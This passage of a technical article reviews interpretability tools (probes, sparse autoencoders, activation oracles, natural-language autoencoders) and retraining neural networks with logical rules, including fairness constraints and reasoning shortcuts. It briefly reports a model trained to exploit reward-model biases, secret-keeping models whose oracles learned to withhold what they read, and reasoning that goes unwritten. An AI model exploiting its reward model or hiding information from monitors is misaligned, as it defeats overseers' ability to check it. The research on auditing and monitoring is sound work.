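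One reason is that they derived the labels for implied frames from the labels for explicit ones. The frame "being located", for example, follows from any of five others, including "buildings" and "roadways". A probe could learn this rule by responding whenever the activations indicate any of the five. It could then detect the implied frame wherever the explicit ones were detectable, whether or not the language model had inferred it.

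The highest-scoring layer also isn't necessarily where the model made an inference. An explicit frame might become readable at layer 5 and an implied one at layer 7, with both peaking at layer 8. Comparing the first layer at which each frame beats its controls would be more informative. Every best layer in the results is a multiple of four, so the researchers may have compared only every fourth layer and missed a shorter gap.

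### A better test of inference

The simplest improvement is to change the sentences. The table compares a probe that recognises words with one that detects an inference the model has made.

| Sentence | From the words alone | From inference |
|---|---|---|
| Gordon is a German Shepherd and Gordon is a carnivore | Carnivore | Carnivore |
| Gordon is a German Shepherd | No answer | Carnivore |
| Gordon is a German Shepherd and Gordon is a rodent | Rodent | Carnivore, contradicting the text |

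Only the last two sentences can distinguish the probes. But the model could still get "carnivore" from a memorised fact about German Shepherds, which invented words would prevent. Suppose the model reads "Every wug is a dax. Every blick is a fep. Gordon is a wug." Gordon is then a dax. Changing the last word to "blick" or swapping "dax" and "fep" in the rules makes him a fep, but doing both makes him a dax again.

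If a tester uses all four versions equally often, no single word reveals the answer. A linear probe can't compute the answer from separate signals for the rules and for Gordon's type, for the same reason that no straight line could separate the striped animals from the plain ones in the earlier example. If the probe succeeds on new invented words, something before it must have combined the two signals. The small neural networks in a Logic Tensor Probe could combine the signals themselves, so they are less suitable here. An untrained model might also mix the signals by chance, so it is important to test one as a control.

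A successful probe would not show whether the model derives the conclusion from the premises. To test that, a tester can edit the activations for "Gordon is a wug" and check whether the signal for "dax" changes, and then whether the model's answer does. Schouten and other researchers ran a related test in *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024). They moved the activations of a premise along a truth direction, and this partly determined how true a related statement appeared. Context that should have made no difference also shifted their probes' results considerably, so the wug test would need to control for it.

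BERT-large and OpenLLaMA-7b are also far weaker than current models, which can often reason in writing before they answer. A current model may have already written its conclusion by the last token, so a tester has to read the activations from before that point. Reasoning steps that a model doesn't write down matter more as models improve. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words.

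Newer tools could help find those steps. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present an improved lens, a linear map from a layer's activations to the concepts the model represents there. In their early tests, it found intermediate results used in the model's reasoning more reliably than two previous versions. A tester could use it to look for "wug" and "dax" at successive layers without training a probe for each word.

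### Sparse autoencoders and neurons

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder is trained without labels. It learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, so that it can approximate any list of activations by adding up a few of them. People or language models then name each feature based on the texts that activate it most.

But the dictionary may lack the concept a tester needs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues showed this with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit the biases of a reward model, a program that scores answers during training. The sparse autoencoder had features for individual biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, but not for the general idea of exploiting a reward model. It didn't reliably help an AI auditor find the cause of the model's behaviour. A linear probe might have detected the idea, but only if someone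 had already suspected it and collected examples.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared single neurons, which need no labelled examples or further training, with trained tools. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They worked about as well as trained methods for steering, which means adding a vector to the activations to change the model's behaviour. Labels therefore seem to help more with detecting a concept than with changing the output. This fits the earlier finding that the best direction for classifying examples can differ from the best direction to move the activations in.

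### Tools that describe activations in words

Other tools translate activations into sentences. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained oracles on a broad mixture of tasks so that they could answer questions very unlike those in training. A tester could ask "Is the user a doctor?" without collecting any examples of doctors.

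A natural language autoencoder, the method introduced by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, doesn't need a question. One language model turns a list of activations into a description, and another tries to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, measured as

1 − (average squared error) ÷ (variance of the activations).

The fraction of variance explained is 0 if the reconstruction is always the average and 1 if it is perfect. The autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8, so 20 to 40 per cent of the variance was missing. A concept that accounts for little variance could be lost entirely, even if a probe trained to detect it would succeed.

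The descriptions can reveal things that nobody had thought to test. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, so the researchers suspected a fault in the training data. They found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

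The researchers also tested whether such descriptions matched something the model used. In one experiment, they offered the model a reward for even numbers while a user asked for an odd one, and it nearly always gave an even number. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. This made the model give odd numbers more often than adding a random vector did. The Logic Tensor Probe experiments included no intervention of this kind.

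But the descriptions often contain false details. Given a text about Korean historical records, the autoencoder named a source that the text didn't mention. Claims about the general theme were more accurate than specific ones, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training.

Oracles have a similar problem, and a question that suggests an answer can make it worse. Rewording a question changed the scores of oracles trained by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues by up to 10 per cent. An oracle's stated confidence may also be a poor guide to whether its answer is correct. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that the direction representing stated confidence in the oracle's own activations is almost unrelated to the direction representing correctness.

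An oracle can also fail to report a concept that is clearly present in the activations. Bersia and Gaintseva trained oracles on the activations of their secret-keeping models, expecting each oracle to become especially good at identifying its own model's word. For cooperative models trained only on the word game, an oracle trained on the original Qwen3-8B named the secret word 94 per cent of the time. Oracles trained on a model with a different secret did so 71 per cent of the time, and those trained on a model with the same secret only 35 per cent. Linear probes could still read the word inside the oracle, so it had received the information but had learned not to report it.

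A probe is easier to check than either tool, because it tests for one fixed concept and a tester can measure its error rate on labelled examples. Probes also work well with these tools. A description can suggest a concept, such as "the user's first language is Russian", and a probe with suitable controls can then test for it across thousands of conversations with little compute. Lindsey considers it increasingly urgent to improve and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly, because more of a model's thinking may go unwritten as models become more capable.

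## Retraining a network with logical rules and checking the result

If a query shows that a network breaks a rule, the user may want to change the network. Training adjusts weights to lower a number called the loss. A Logic Tensor Network uses

L = 1 − (overall satisfaction level of the rules),

so lowering the loss makes the rules truer. The training labels can enter the loss as rules too. For a network that approves loans, approve(x) should be true of every application that people approved and false of every one they rejected.

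In Wagner and d'Avila Garcez's method, the user queries the trained network with rules it ought to obey and adds any that fall below a chosen satisfaction level to the list of rules used in training. Training then resumes from the saved weights, and the user repeats the cycle until satisfied with the results.

### When the rules crowd out the labels

Suppose the labels have a satisfaction level of 0.95 and a new rule has 0.09. Combining them with the "for all" formula at p = 2 gives a loss of √((0.05² + 0.91²)/2), or 0.64. At this point, a small improvement in the rule lowers the loss about 18 times as much as an equal improvement in the labels, because the rule's shortfall of 0.91 is about 18 times the labels' shortfall of 0.05. Training may therefore make some correct answers wrong in order to satisfy the rule.

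*Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Predictive Process Monitoring via Two-Stage Logic Tensor Networks* reports that a logic tensor network (LTN) for hospital records of sepsis patients was 82.6 per cent accurate when trained on the labels alone. Adding medical and procedural rules cut its accuracy to 21.4 per cent, because the network made the rules vacuously true.

The researchers fixed this by first training with a weight of 0.8 on the labels and 0.2 on the rules, then dropping rules whose truth values were low or varied widely between cases. Accuracy rose to 89.4 per cent. An ordinary network without logic reached 88.7 per cent, so the rules added little accuracy, although they raised the F1 score from 70.6 to 75.8 per cent. The selection step would also keep a rule whose condition almost never holds, because such a rule has a high and steady truth value.

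### The quagga revision

Wagner and d'Avila Garcez used retraining to stop GoogLeNet from labelling the quagga a zebra. They added a probe for black-and-white things, bw(x), and this rule:

∀x: equid(x) ∧ stripe(x) ∧ ¬bw(x) → ¬zebra(x).

Under the rule, a striped member of the horse family that isn't black and white is not a zebra. The rule's satisfaction level rose from 0.09 to 0.94 in five iterations of training. The quagga's zebra value fell to 0.08, while its value for "equid and stripe" was still 0.97.

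The starting value of 0.09 suggests that the images were not an ordinary sample. In product logic, the rule's failure on an image is the truth value of its condition multiplied by the zebra output. At p = 2, a value of 0.09 means that the squared failures averaged 0.91², or 0.83. Since no failure can exceed 1, the rule must have failed on at least 83 per cent of the images. If these were the 3,000 ImageNet images from the earlier query, nearly 2,500 of them would have to show striped, horse-like animals of the wrong colour. An ordinary sample of that size with three such animals would have started at about 0.97, because the rule's condition would rarely have held.

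The 0.09 therefore probably comes from the quagga picture alone or from a few similar pictures. It can't support the researchers' broader conclusion that the network now treats only black-and-white animals as zebras.

A high final value also does not show how the network came to satisfy the rule. If the condition is 0.94 and the zebra output is 0.97, the rule's value is 1 − 0.94 × 0.97 = 0.09. Lowering either the zebra output or the condition to 0.08 raises the rule's value to 0.92. The network could lower the condition by no longer detecting the stripes, or by representing a brown coat as black and white.

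The value of 0.97 for "equid and stripe" rules out most of this, but the researchers don't report the black-and-white probe's value. That value can be calculated if both satisfaction levels come from the quagga picture. Before retraining, "not black and white" must have been above 0.9 for the rule to fail so badly. Afterwards it must have been about 0.06 ÷ (0.97 × 0.08) = 0.77, or between 0.66 and 0.90 allowing for rounding. On that assumption, most of the improvement came from the zebra output, as intended, but the quagga picture also scored slightly higher on "black and white".

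Wagner and d'Avila Garcez warn that retraining commonly makes networks forget what they had learned, but they report no measurement of this for the quagga revision. Several checks would have been useful:

| Check | Problem it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on all 1,000 classes | The network has forgotten other things |
| Real zebras at sunset, covered in mud or under yellow light | The rule has removed zebras along with the quagga |
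| New pictures of quaggas, or zebra photographs recoloured brown | The network has learned one picture instead of the rule |
| Black-and-white photographs of quaggas | The probe responds to the photograph's colours, not the animal's |
| The quagga's new label | The network has replaced one wrong label with another |

The last check matters because ImageNet's 1,000 classes don't include the quagga. Lowering the zebra output moves probability to another class, which may fit the animal less well.

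### Retraining for fairness

The fairness experiments have more extensive results. In *Neural-Symbolic Integration for Fairness in AI* (2021), Wagner and d'Avila Garcez retrained networks that made predictions about people. These experiments didn't use probes, because the data already recorded each person's gender or race.

They began with simulated credit applications in which men and women were equally creditworthy, but the data under-reported women's errors. They divided each gender into five groups by true creditworthiness and added one rule per group. For the lowest fifth, the rule was

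∀x ∈ F₁, y ∈ M₁: default(x) ↔ default(y),

where ↔ means that the two sides should have the same truth value. In other words, the network should predict default for a woman in this group if and only if it does so for a man in the matching group. Retraining cut the measured disparity between men and women from 0.64 to less than 0.001.

Real data don't include a person's true creditworthiness, so for three public datasets the researchers ranked people within each protected and unprotected group by the network's own output. They split each ranking into fifths and required equal predictions for matching fifths. The datasets covered income (45,222 people), credit risk (1,000) and reoffending (6,172), according to Wagner's thesis. The protected attribute was gender in the first two and race in the third.

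They used two measures of fairness. Demographic parity is the difference between two groups' rates of positive predictions, so 0 is ideal. Disparate impact is the ratio of those rates, so 1 is ideal, and a common industry rule requires at least 0.8. If 2 per cent of women and 5 per cent of men get a positive prediction, the difference is only 0.03 but the ratio is 0.4.

Before retraining, the difference was at least 0.03 and the ratio at most 0.4 on every dataset. After retraining, the networks met the thresholds that an earlier study had proposed for both measures. Their accuracy was on average 7.1 per cent higher than with the earlier study's method, which also built fairness constraints into a neural network's loss.

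Every method in that comparison had fairness constraints, so it doesn't show how much accuracy the same network lost or gained through retraining. The success on the two measures is also less surprising than it looks, because if matching fifths of two groups get the same outputs, the groups automatically have the same rate of positive predictions. The experiment shows that training can enforce the rule, but it doesn't show that the rule captures what is fair.

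The satisfaction level is a poor measure of equal treatment. The researchers took values below 0.5 as a sign of unfairness, but a network that gives everyone an output of 0.5 barely passes this test, even though it treats everyone equally. In product logic, each direction of ↔ then has a value of 0.75, and both together have 0.75², or about 0.56. Training can raise the value by pushing everyone's outputs towards 0 or 1, which makes the predictions more confident but no fairer.

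### Satisfying every rule with the wrong concepts

In the fairness experiments, "female" keeps its meaning during training because it comes from the data, but the meaning of a concept that the network computes can change. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) analyses reasoning shortcuts, in which a network gives accurate answers that obey every rule while its concepts mean something other than their names.

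One driving example uses the rule "stop if and only if there is a pedestrian or a red light". The network learns from pictures labelled "stop" or "go", without labels for the two concepts. Suppose it swaps the two. Its answers are still correct under this rule, but the error shows up under a rule for ambulances, which may pass a red light in an emergency if nobody is crossing.

| On the road | Network's concepts | Ordinary rule | Ambulance rule | Correct for ambulance |
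|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red light only | Pedestrian only | Stop | Stop | Go |
| Pedestrian only | Red light only | Stop | Go | Stop |
| Both | Both | Stop | Stop | Stop |
| Neither | Neither | Go | Go | Go |

Swapping the concepts is one of many shortcuts. Three of the four combinations lead to "stop", and a sufficiently flexible network can represent each of them as any of the three without changing a decision. That gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways to assign the concepts, of which 26 are wrong. In general, M combinations that lead to the same answer multiply this count by Mᴹ.

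More pictures don't help here, because all 27 assignments give the right answer for every combination. Replacing the LTN with another standard way of combining networks with logic doesn't help either. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues explain in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) that shortcuts that always replace a given combination with the same alternative affect all these systems equally.

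### When rules determine what a concept means

The rules and labels determine the concepts when only the intended assignment can satisfy them. In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) study this condition with a puzzle. A network's four outputs should stand for the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3, each used once. The only rules are that the first and last digits add up to 3, and so do the middle two.

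One pair must be 0 and 3 and the other 1 and 2. Either pair can be 0 and 3, and each pair can be in either order, so eight assignments satisfy the rules. Labelling the second output as 1 makes the third output 2 and leaves two assignments, (0, 1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2, 0). Labelling the first output as 0 then leaves only (0, 1, 2, 3).

Takemura and colleagues prove that in favourable cases the number of labels needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible assignments. In the worst case, people have to label every ambiguous output.

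Checking only for swaps can miss shortcuts. Suppose three outputs should be 0, 1 and 2, and the rules say that each is one more than the output before it, counting 0 as the number after 2. Swapping any two digits breaks a rule, but (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1) satisfy them all. Deciding whether a set of rules has no shortcuts is coNP-complete. A single alternative assignment proves that a shortcut exists, but no known method can quickly rule one out in every case. One program does the check exactly, and another, countrss, estimates how many shortcuts a task allows before anyone trains a network.

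### Remedies

Adding rules helps if the rules distinguish the concepts that the network confuses. For the car, the survey by Marconato and colleagues suggests a rule that red and green lights never appear together. A network that reports a red light whenever it detects a pedestrian would then break the rule in pictures with a pedestrian and a green light. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) confirms in experiments that background knowledge about concepts helps only when it resolves an ambiguity that the task labels leave open.

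Restricting the network can remove shortcuts too. Suppose a network must output 1 if two handwritten bits differ and 0 if they match. If it reads both bits together, it has 15 shortcuts. If it has to read each bit separately and in the same way, the only remaining shortcut is to read every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0. Changing the task to adding the bits removes that shortcut.

Labelling the concepts is the most direct remedy, but it takes a lot of work, and a flexible network may need labels for every combination of concepts. Making the network reconstruct the image from its concepts takes less work. This discourages it from merging two digits into one concept, because that concept wouldn't specify which digit to draw. It doesn't prevent the network from swapping two digits, because the part that draws the image can learn the swapped names. Marconato and Teso (2023) discuss the limits of both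 remedies in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*.

Two newer methods change the network's design. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) uses prototypes, which are typical examples of each concept, and reports very good results on difficult tests with few labels. Its theoretical guarantee assumes that examples of a concept form clusters in the network's activations. This may not hold for a concept such as "striped" if striped cloth and striped animals produce very different activations. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, 2026) encodes rules and constraints in a single matrix. Takemura and Inoue find that how a system connects its logic to the network is critical to reducing shortcuts.

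When labels are scarce, a tester can train several networks and compare their concepts. If the networks give the same answers but disagree about the concepts, the rules leave the concepts ambiguous. Agreement is weaker evidence that the concepts are right, since the networks may all have learned the same shortcut.

### Whether querying catches shortcuts

Wagner and d'Avila Garcez respond to this problem in *A neurosymbolic approach to AI alignment*. They expect the risk of shortcuts to fall when a person queries the network and corrects it with new rules. They don't test this in the article, but an experiment in Wagner's thesis gives it some support.

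Wagner trained an LTN on a family tree of 17 people, using 22 facts about who was whose parent and a few rules about parents and ancestors. The network satisfied these rules almost completely, but only 43 per cent of the ancestor relations it inferred were correct. The training facts were all positive, so the network inferred far too many relations. Two further queries, about who is *not* a parent or an ancestor, revealed this problem, with values of only about 0.37. After three rounds of added rules, precision rose to 84 per cent.

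The network there broke rules that the user hadn't yet thought to check. A true shortcut is harder to catch by querying. If the user's rules treat pedestrians and red lights alike, swapping the two doesn't change any rule's value, so querying those rules can't reveal the swap. The user needs a rule that distinguishes them, or a picture whose content they already know. For example, if the network gave "red light" a value of 0.97 for a photograph of a pedestrian on a road without traffic lights, the user would notice the swap at once. So Wagner and d'Avila Garcez are right about querying individual pictures, but their claim doesn't hold for a user who queries only general rules.

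A low value also doesn't show whether the network or the rule is wrong. One of the two queries that exposed the family-tree problem is false as printed in the thesis. It states that if x is not a parent of y, and y is a parent of z, then x is not an ancestor of z, but x could be z's other parent or a grandparent of y. When Wagner added rules about who isn't an ancestor, the share of true ancestor relations the network found fell from 100 to 91 per cent. A false rule like this could explain the drop, because training would push the network to satisfy it.

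### Fitting fresh probes after retraining

Even a probe that was accurate at the start may become inaccurate after retraining, because it relies on fixed directions in a layer's activations and retraining can change what those directions represent. In the toy network with one activation for grass and one for stripes, swapping the two activations and the weights applied to them leaves every output the same, but the old stripe probe now detects grass.

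Real retraining is unlikely to cause such a neat exchange, but the rule still pushes the network in a harmful direction. Training lowers a loss computed with the old probes. If a small change in the activations makes the old black-and-white probe respond to a brown coat, the network satisfies the quagga rule better without any change in the zebra label. The old probe is then an unreliable test of whether retraining worked.

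The tester therefore needs new positive and negative examples that played no part in retraining. Testing the old probe on some of them, and training a fresh probe on the rest, separates three cases:

| Old probe on new examples | Fresh probe | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Accurate | The concept is still readable in the same direction |
| Inaccurate | Accurate | The concept is still readable, but in a different direction |
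| Inaccurate | Inaccurate | Retraining has made the concept harder to read |

The fresh probes need the same controls as the originals, since entangled examples would skew both in the same way. The tester can then recalculate the rule's value with the fresh probes. If the value drops from, say, 0.94 to 0.5, the network has mostly learned to satisfy the old probes.

The tester can also prevent the problem by training only the layers after the one that the probes read. The activations at that layer then stay the same, and so do the readings of any probes the tester leaves unchanged. For probes on the layer just before GoogLeNet's final classifier, this would mean retraining only the classifier. That limits what the network can learn, but any improvement in how well it satisfies the rule would have to come from changes in the zebra output.
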